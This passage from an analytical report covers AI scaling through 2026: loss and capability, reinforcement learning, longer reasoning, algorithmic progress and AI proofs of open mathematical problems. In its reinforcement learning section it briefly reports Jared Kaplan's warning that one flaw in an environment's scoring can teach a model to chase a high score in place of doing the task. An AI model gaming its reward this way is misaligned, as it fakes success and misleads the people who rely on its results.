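| 1% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 8% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 29% |
| 0.125% | 99% | 54% |

Each row in the first column improves on the one before by the same proportion, so a researcher who measured errors per step would see a smooth trend. A researcher who tested only the long task would see the model fail almost every time at the 1% row and then, three halvings later, succeed more often than not. One who tested only the short task would see the score rise slowly from 90% to 99% and might conclude that progress had almost stopped.

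The jump in the last column still matters to users. At a 0.7% success rate, a user needs about 150 attempts per success, compared with fewer than two at 61%. If an attempt costs $100, the cost of a success falls from about $15,000 to $165. Without a cheap way to check results, the model with the 0.7% success rate is useless however little each attempt costs, because its rare successes are mixed with many failures that may look just as good. Partial credit also has little value here, since an argument with 499 valid steps and one false one is usually not a proof.

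The calculation leaves out two features of real work, which have opposite effects on the success rate. Steps differ in difficulty, and a single step beyond the model's ability can block the whole task, however reliable the model is on the others. But an agent can run its code, notice an error and go back to fix it. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its success rate rises from 0.7% to 61% without any change in the base model or its loss.

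A qualitative jump in ability could come from any improvement that lowers the effective error rate, so it is not by itself evidence of a better base model. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published figures connecting their models' losses to reliability per step.

### Which abilities came at which loss?

Pachocki nevertheless ties particular abilities to particular losses, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). In his account, fluent conversation came at about 0.99, the loss of GPT-3.5. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could make useful progress by reasoning in writing, which became the starting point for the later reasoning models. Major gains in computer security and mathematics came below 0.8, and solutions to open mathematical problems began to arrive at about 0.76. Pachocki recalls that these solutions appeared "one after the other" in a single Slack thread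 soon after OpenAI switched to the model with that loss.

That account fits well with how errors accumulate over long tasks. A research proof requires many correct steps, so a model somewhat better at each step could start to finish proofs that earlier models almost always got wrong. But the sequence includes only a handful of models, and those with a loss below 0.8 also had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4 and much more inference compute. The results would look almost the same if lower loss had contributed only part of the gain.

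The thresholds are also unlikely to be permanent. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. They also report that the first experiments on following written instructions found a benefit only at 68 billion parameters, but within about a year later ones got similar behavior from a model with 11 billion. If better methods can move thresholds in model size, they can presumably move thresholds in loss too.

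KIberblick reports that Pachocki does not know which new abilities to expect at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks that possibly nobody is testing for them today. This makes the forecast hard to check, because models will surely do something new by the time they reach a loss of 0.69, and almost any advance could count as confirmation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the vertical axis (quoted by Mowshowitz). The closest thing to a prediction in the emergence literature came in 2022, when Wei and colleagues named tasks that no model could yet do, including chess and challenging mathematics, as prime candidates for future emergence. They were right about mathematics, but they didn't say at what date, compute budget or loss it would emerge, and they warned that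 some abilities might never emerge.

Forecasters have tried the more modest task of predicting scores on existing tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods by checking their predictions against past results. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a composite of many benchmarks, and then derived the score from that. These methods can project scores that have already begun to rise, but they cannot be used to identify abilities for which no one has built a test.

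A fair test of the mapping would need predictions made in advance. OpenAI could choose tasks at which its current models almost never succeed, record which ones it expects models to be able to do by the time loss reaches 0.69, and compare those predictions with the results. Without them, the mapping describes past results and supports only a loose expectation that lower loss will bring some new ability.

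### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's December post contains the clearest evidence that much of a model's ability is not reflected in its loss. It pairs several models' losses with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage reports the following values.

| Model | Loss of its base model | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
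| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

OpenAI's losses cannot be compared with Anthropic's, but the pattern within each company is clear. GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so that difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which raised capability a lot but hardly changed the loss.

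GPT-4.5 is a harder case for ranking models by loss. Its base model predicts code better than o3's, but GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower on this index. It was a bigger model but lacked o3's training in long reasoning, which raised the score more than the extra size did.

The table also contains evidence that loss matters. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the only two OpenAI models in it that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores ten points higher. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4.5 came out nine months later, and OpenAI's other methods had presumably improved by then. But no other comparison in the table comes closer to isolating the effect of the base model.

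Kaplan himself interprets loss as setting a lower bound on capability. A base model with a given loss can do at least a certain amount after ordinary later training. RL, longer reasoning and better tools add capability that the loss does not reflect. In the table, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are near the bound for their losses, and o1 and o3 are well above it. Lowering the loss raises the minimum but does not determine how far above it a finished model will be.

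This is only a rule of thumb. A developer could pretrain a model well but train it badly afterwards, leaving it below the expected level, and KIberblick mentions a January 2026 paper from Google DeepMind showing that the model with lower perplexity is not always the better one. The bound is also loose, since scores at a loss of about 0.90 ranged from 127 to 149 within a year. Ivanov estimates that open-weight models' scores at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the frontier, which suggests a similar looseness.

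The table also doesn't show how many points a given fall in loss adds. At the rate implied by the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the drop from 0.90 to 0.76 would have raised the minimum by 50 points, more than three years of progress at the pace Epoch AI measured. No index recorded a rise like that in 2026.

### Why the capability indices did not bend in 2026

The capability indices did not speed up along with the fall in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesizes that this is because models also differ in how well they use long outputs, a skill that could include exploring several approaches, checking work and giving up on dead ends. As Techkoll notes, both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a score can rise through this skill as well as through a better base model.

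An example with invented numbers shows how this could hide a break. Suppose that in 2025 a company's score on the index rises by 14 points, 2 from better base models and 12 from better use of long outputs. In 2026 the base models improve much faster and contribute 9 points, while gains from long outputs slow to 5. The total is 14 in both years, so the index rises in a straight line even though the loss curve bends sharply.

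The timing of earlier changes gives the hypothesis some support. OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024 with its first reasoning models, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's later speedup may also be an effect of large-scale RL on reasoning. If so, the visible speedups in the index have come from better use of long outputs rather than from better base models.

The explanation's weakness is that one source of progress has to slow down at about the time the other speeds up, and by a similar amount. That coincidence is possible, since a company has limited staff and chips and may move them from one kind of training to the other. A simple delay would also explain the data. If OpenAI had less time to apply RL to its 2026 base models than to their predecessors, part of the benefit of lower loss might appear only in later products. Capability indices also have no natural unit, so a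 straight line on one scale could be a curve on another.

METR could distinguish these possibilities by giving old and new models the same tight limit on output. If its researchers are right, scores under that limit should follow the loss more closely and start rising faster in 2026.

### What pretraining compute buys after later training

OpenAI and Anthropic publish too few models, with too little detail, to settle how pretraining limits what a finished model can do. Open-weight models are less capable but far more numerous. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of them to study how high a model's score can go after later training, given the compute used in pretraining. It combines about 5,000 existing results with new evaluations of about 2,400 models.

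Average scores would not answer this, because many developers train a good base model badly. The single best score would not either, since one freak result could distort it. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated the 98th percentile, the level that only 2% of models with similar pretraining compute exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the score at the bottom of the curve, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set the position and steepness of the rise. The curve was tested by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. If the limit had not moved, about 98% of the newer models should score below the curve.

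| Benchmark | Content | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Did the limit hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set from mathematics competitions | 54% | No |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
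| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

On the four benchmarks marked "Yes", the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the target. Base models trained with more compute quite often scored lower than ones trained with less, but the upper limit of scores after later training rose much more consistently with compute. Part of this difference is statistical, because the top of a large group's scores varies less than any individual model's score.

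These results give qualified support for a link between pretraining and ability. The tests covered only the range of compute that earlier models had reached, so they do not show that the curve holds for larger models. The first three periods end in December 2024 and the last in March 2025, which leaves little time for methods to change. Accounting for compute also improved the predictions less than one might expect. For newer models, the S-shaped curve had an average calibration error of 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a rule that ignored compute and assigned every model the same limit.

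In mathematics, unlike the other areas, newer models kept exceeding the earlier limit, so the same pretraining compute produced more ability than before. Zhang and colleagues estimate that between the start and end of their data, the score a 13-billion-parameter model could attain rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest competition problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. Some of this reflects extra pretraining, since developers now train small models on much more text. But large models kept a clear lead on MMLU-Pro, while in mathematics small models could score too high for a large lead to be possible. Before any later training, base models were already close to the limit on knowledge but far below it on mathematics.

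Pachocki's leading example of an ability that came with lower loss is therefore mathematics, where open-weight models gained most from sources other than lower loss. But his example concerns open problems, while the open-weight models improved on competition problems. Competition problems have known answers, so they are easy to use as RL training tasks, and a small model can learn to solve them. Open conjectures may require broader knowledge and longer chains of correct steps, so a stronger base model could matter more. Results on competition benchmarks cannot establish how much of OpenAI's success with open problems came from its better base model.

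## How much of the gain comes from scale, and how much from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, data and better methods?

Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's base models hardly improved, so most of its progress came from other sources. According to the best measurements, RL combined with longer reasoning produced most of the gains on hard benchmarks in those years, and better data and methods produced much of the improvement in base models. But all of these sources depend partly on scale. A larger model improves more from the same amount of RL, some methods help only in very large training runs, and developers find better methods by running expensive experiments.

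### Reinforcement learning

RL works best on tasks that a program can check. In a common version, the model makes 16 attempts at the same problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. It makes the tokens in attempts with a positive result more probable and the tokens in attempts with a negative result less probable. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the result is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all 16 fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

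A model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before RL can teach it to do so reliably, and that initial ability comes from pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which studies the link between pretraining and RL in models that learn chess, cites a theoretical argument that RL can succeed only if the pretrained model already assigns enough probability to good responses. The checker also has to be sound. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trains on thousands of RL environments, and Jared Kaplan warns that a single oversight in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task.

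The most thorough public study of what RL compute buys is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, and measured how many held-out mathematics problems a model solved as training went on. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

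R is the share of problems the model solves after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. The table uses invented values: a start of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and B = 1.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Problems solved |
|---|---|
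| 1,000 | 23.6% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% |

The first two tenfold increases add about 16 points each, and the third adds only 3. But each curve describes one model on one set of problems. A model whose score has levelled off on school competition problems may still be at the start of its curve on harder ones, so a flat curve does not show that RL has stopped working in general.

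The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer with more numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, but the same change made little difference to the model Khatri and colleagues tested once they had added their other improvements. With their final recipe, they fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But this is only a twofold extrapolation, far shorter than the 300-fold one that Marin tested for pretraining.

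In the same study, Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. RL therefore achieves more when the base model is bigger and when there is enough compute for longer answers.

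Later researchers are more cautious about how well such curves apply to other settings. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the accuracy of their forecasts varied with the mix of training problems and the type of test. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, could forecast the results of small game-playing agents at up to 100 times the compute, but only after replacing the raw game score with a chess-style rating. They doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

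RL also used unusually little compute at first. DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on RL for R1-Zero as on pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Starting from that level, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by about a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5, and later ones each multiply it by close to ten. Some of the rapid progress from RL in 2024 and 2025 came from scaling up from this low starting point, which a developer can do only once.

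### Does RL teach new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new ways to reason or only makes it use the ones it already has more often. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They measured how often a model solved a problem in one attempt (Pass@1) and at least once in 1,024 attempts (Pass@1024).

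Most often, Pass@1 rose while Pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. The trained model was more reliable, but it could not solve some problems that the base model could solve with enough attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task on which the base Qwen model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised both Pass@1, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and Pass@1024, from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen's strategies on 240 questions before and after training. Training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model could never have used these strategies, and Cheng and colleagues explain their results mostly as a shift among strategies the model already had.

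If that explanation is right, RL depends heavily on pretraining, because it mainly selects from what pretraining supplied. The practical gain can still be very large. A strategy that a model uses once in 500 attempts is nearly useless in a task with hundreds of steps, and RL can make it the model's first choice. The experiment used two small models and only 200 training steps. Frontier developers train for much longer and on far more kinds of task, so the experiment may understate what RL adds to their models.

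### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models also write much longer answers than their predecessors, so each use costs more. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the effect of longer answers from the direct effect of RL. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a stand-in for the model before reasoning training, by plotting their scores against the number of tokens they wrote.

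The reasoning model's scores rose in a roughly straight line as the number of tokens multiplied, and the older model's score was slightly below that line. Ord credited RL with the improvement at equal length and longer reasoning with the rest of the gain.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
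| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord had to assume that the two Claude models shared a base model. Anthropic has since published the same pretraining loss for both, 0.279, which supports the assumption. The comparison still covers only one pair of models. The fitted line also cannot stay straight near 0% or 100%, which affects the 92% figure most.

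The split also depends on how one counts a gain that needs both RL and longer reasoning. In Ord's account, RL taught the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long. The older model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens, in which case all of the improvement required RL and most of it also required longer answers. The table measures how much of the gain users must pay for each time they run the model, and does not show that RL contributed only 8% to 37%.

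A model's cost per task can rise because it takes on larger tasks or because it spends more on the same tasks, for example by writing longer answers. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts only the second as inference scaling. Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour task and a model does it for $3. If a newer model completes a ten-hour task for $30, its cost per task is ten times higher, but the person would charge $1,000, so the model still costs 3% as much. Spending $30 on the one-hour task to get a better result would be inference scaling. Progress that relied mostly on this would eventually become too expensive to use, since the spending can't keep rising once the model costs as much as the person.

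Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, although its charts use invented data. METR's records also suggest this. When models succeeded at tasks near the limit of their ability, they typically cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share did not rise from one generation to the next. In another essay, Ord agrees that it would be harmless for cost to grow at the same rate as task length, but considers it plausible that the cost of peak performance has been growing exponentially.

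The two arguments are compatible because they cover different periods. Ord's benchmarks contain the same questions for both models, so a 30-fold increase in tokens on them is inference scaling even by Redwood Research's definition. That increase happened when developers first introduced reasoning models, whereas Redwood Research's argument concerns later progress from one reasoning model to the next. Mathematics may be an exception in both periods. Where a computer can check the answer, Redwood Research expects extra compute to keep helping, though with poor returns, and suggests that eight times the compute might double the length of task a model can do.

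The cost of a given level of performance also falls quickly after a model first reaches it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, but it warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

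Epoch AI also doubts Ord's estimate that a developer needs 10,000 times the RL compute to match the benefit of 100 times the inference compute. Ord based it on slopes read from an OpenAI chart with few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and better RL methods have since appeared. Epoch AI points out that in Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the best recipe's curve is more than twice as steep as that of a widely used older method.

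### Better data and better methods

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same result with less training compute. It is usually measured as a multiplier, so a new method that needs a third of the compute is a threefold gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) asked how much of the gain since 2019 came from better training text and how much from better model recipes, meaning the network's design and the training procedure. They took a public recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with many combinations of recipe and text.

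The researchers could not compare the models by loss, because a model has lower loss on text similar to its training data, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were largely independent, since a newer collection of text helped old and new recipes by similar amounts.

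The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contained only about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, Ultra-FineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web and uses a classifier trained to select the pages most likely to improve a model. "Better data" here includes more text as well as better filtering.

The figure for recipes agrees with a separate estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that changes to the learning algorithm have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself, which made a huge difference.

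Together, Patel and Han's two gains come to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Other estimates are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year, or nearly 47,000 times if sustained for six years. One likely reason for the difference is that Ho and colleagues compared finished models, whose scores can also reflect better RL and other later training. The other is that Patel and Han's training runs were small, with the largest using about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. They do not expect their results to hold for frontier models.

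Patel and Han give reasons to doubt that their small-model results on data and network design carry over to large models. A small model can store little, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from a much wider range. Strict filtering can even harm a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model must train on it dozens of times. Much research on network design has aimed to make large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, and experiments with small models show almost none of that benefit. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data, which is text written by other models. They consider it a crucial question whether such data can replace fresh human text as that runs short.

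Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is the strongest evidence from a leading lab that methods matter more than the size of a training run. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that many used far less. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform*.

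Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, and thinks such progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. That is an insider's judgment, and Anthropic has not published the calculations behind it. A run of 10²⁶ operations would still use about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, so Anthropic's models could owe a lot to the scaling of earlier years even if recent gains came mainly from other sources.

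One can estimate the split from the two growth rates. If methods improve sixfold a year and training compute grows threefold, together they have the same effect as 18 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally, methods account for 62% of that gain. If training compute only doubles, their share is 72%. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar estimate, that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress. These figures assume that a gain from methods is the same at every scale, which is often untrue.

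### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network. In the example, using the design is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

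Suppose a company adopts this design and also increases its training compute from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ operations. The final model is as good as one trained with the old design on 400,000 times the original compute. The share of that gain due to the new design depends on which change one counts first.

| Order of the two changes | Credit to the method | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the method, then scale up | 1.1 times | about 364,000 times |
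| Scale up, then adopt the method | 4 times | 100,000 times |

Both rows describe the same two models, but they differ by a factor of about 3.6. That part of the gain requires both the method and the scale, so no measurement can assign it to one of them alone. This is another reason experiments at 10¹⁹ operations and estimates from frontier models give such different rates of algorithmic progress.

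Davidson argues that the problem is modest when companies measure over short periods. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, the usual calculation credits the new methods with a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a model with its 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the gain at constant scale is 2.5 times. The 2025 and 2026 models differ only threefold in compute, so comparing them mixes in much less of the effect of scale than comparing models a thousandfold apart.

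Compute also matters before the final training run, because researchers find better methods by testing many ideas, and most tests need a lot of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, quadrupling a company's research compute while keeping the same researchers makes progress about 1.9 times as fast. The exponents are one researcher's estimate, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on them.

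Anthropic has bought more chips. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this presumably goes to serving customers. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use so much of it. Anthropic's statements are therefore evidence that progress doesn't require ever larger training runs, but not that it can continue without more compute.

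### Was Claude Mythos Preview a larger model?

Claude Mythos Preview, announced by Anthropic in April 2026 and known for its results in computer security, is a useful test of how far outsiders can separate these causes. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the scores rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Many observers took this as a sign that a larger model had produced a sudden gain.

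Anthropic has not published the model's size or training compute. The statement about 10²⁶ operations covers only "most" Claude models of 2026, so Mythos Preview and the related Fable models could be exceptions, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN.

Claude Opus 4.7, the next model to come out after Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. If Anthropic had found a better RL method that worked for all its models, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. Its score suggests that Mythos Preview's advantage was specific to that model. A larger base model could explain this, but so could a new pretraining method, if Anthropic built Opus 4.7 on an older base model trained without it.

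Anthropic's loss figures suggest that Mythos Preview has a stronger base model than earlier Sonnet models, but they don't show why. Its loss is 0.250, compared with 0.279 for the Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025. Fable 5, released two months after Mythos Preview, has the same loss, so the two probably share a base model. 机器之心, reporting Kaplan's comparison of four later models, describes their base models as growing larger and more capable from Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If the Fable line was already larger than the Opus line in the spring, Mythos Preview was larger than the Opus models of its time.

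Price is weaker evidence of a model's size. Larger models cost more to run, so a high price may mean a large model, but it may also reflect scarce chips or a lack of competition. The method is also imprecise. Nesov first inferred from the prices of the Opus 4 models that they had about 650 billion active parameters. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov used the same prices but lowered the guess to about 450 billion and halved the estimated training compute, mainly by assuming that the company uses its chips less efficiently and trains at higher numerical precision.

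A larger base model is the most likely main cause of the jump, though the evidence is indirect and Anthropic may have improved its pretraining methods at the same time. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has a loss of 0.243, lower than Mythos Preview's, and an AECI score of 177.4, compared with 169.9 for Fable 5. Nesov suspects that it benefited from new pretraining methods equivalent to about three times the compute. If Opus 5.5 is also the smaller model, as Kaplan's ordering suggests, Anthropic took only about five months to match the larger model's results with better methods.

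## What do recent results on mathematical conjectures show?

In the summer of 2025, the best AI models performed about as well as top high school students in mathematics competitions. By the end of November 2026, AI models and the mathematicians working with them had settled the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of less famous open questions. This is a qualitative jump in ability, and computer-checked proofs make the jump unusually hard to dispute. The results are weaker evidence about scaling, because the labs changed the model, the inference compute and the human guidance between attempts.

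### From test questions to open problems

Scores on Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems rose quickly. Leading models solved less than 2% of the problems when they were introduced in November 2024. OpenAI's o4-mini reached about 27% in April 2025, and by September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters, but he had predicted only 32% by the end of 2026.

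In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that this shocked mathematicians but did not mean that AI would make important advances in research. Olympiad problems have known answers, unlike the open problems of research mathematics.

Epoch AI added a set of open problems to FrontierMath in February 2026. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that by late March, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had all solved the same problem, about hypergraphs, which are networks where one link can join more than two points. Success by three companies' public models suggests a general rise in ability more than one lab's special method. But according to a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, written after OpenAI's first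 batch of results that summer, only three of the 50 problems had been solved, mostly among the less interesting ones.

Stronger results came between May and August. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Paul Erdős had proposed that among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers in a test called First Proof. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that answers to seven of the ten problems received a passing grade across four AI systems.

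OpenAI then published solutions to ten problems where the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model also wrote versions that a computer could check. Willison (2026) understands the cost to be under $2,000 in tokens per problem, but points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

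### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call blowup. Real water does not reach infinite speed, so blowup would mean that the equations sometimes fail to describe real fluids.

A fluid's speed can become infinite in finite time if a pattern in the flow keeps producing smaller copies of itself. Suppose each copy is half as large as the one before, moves twice as fast and lasts a quarter as long. If the first lasts one second, all the copies together last 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and by then the speed has doubled infinitely many times.

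The Millennium Prize version of the problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, allows an outside force to push the fluid as long as the force is smooth. As Quanta Magazine explains, this condition excludes the awkward forces that mathematicians had sometimes used to make fluids behave oddly.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a promising way to construct a blowup. As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes it, they start with a flow and add a small, localized ripple at a much finer scale. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates. The ripple then amplifies a still finer one in the same way, and so on. Their earlier versions needed a non-smooth force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with significant AI input, made the method work with smooth forces for several equations,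 including the three-dimensional Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction.

They published this early, hours before OpenAI announced on September 8 that it had proved blowup with a smooth force for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Live Science*. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one agent about a century.

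Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumors about the proof's origins were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement.

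The dispute affects how much the result shows about the model. Knowing which of several approaches works helps a lot in research, especially when a company is deciding which one 10,000 agents should pursue. If OpenAI had such a hint, its agents were completing a plan that people had chosen; otherwise, the agents or their operators also picked the right approach. In either case, the earlier papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were public, so the agents had prior work to build on. But they still had to deal with friction, which tends to smooth out the fine ripples that the construction needs.

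OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen's finding that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof establishes the theorem on its own, but it does not guarantee that the written argument, which people would read and learn from, is sound.

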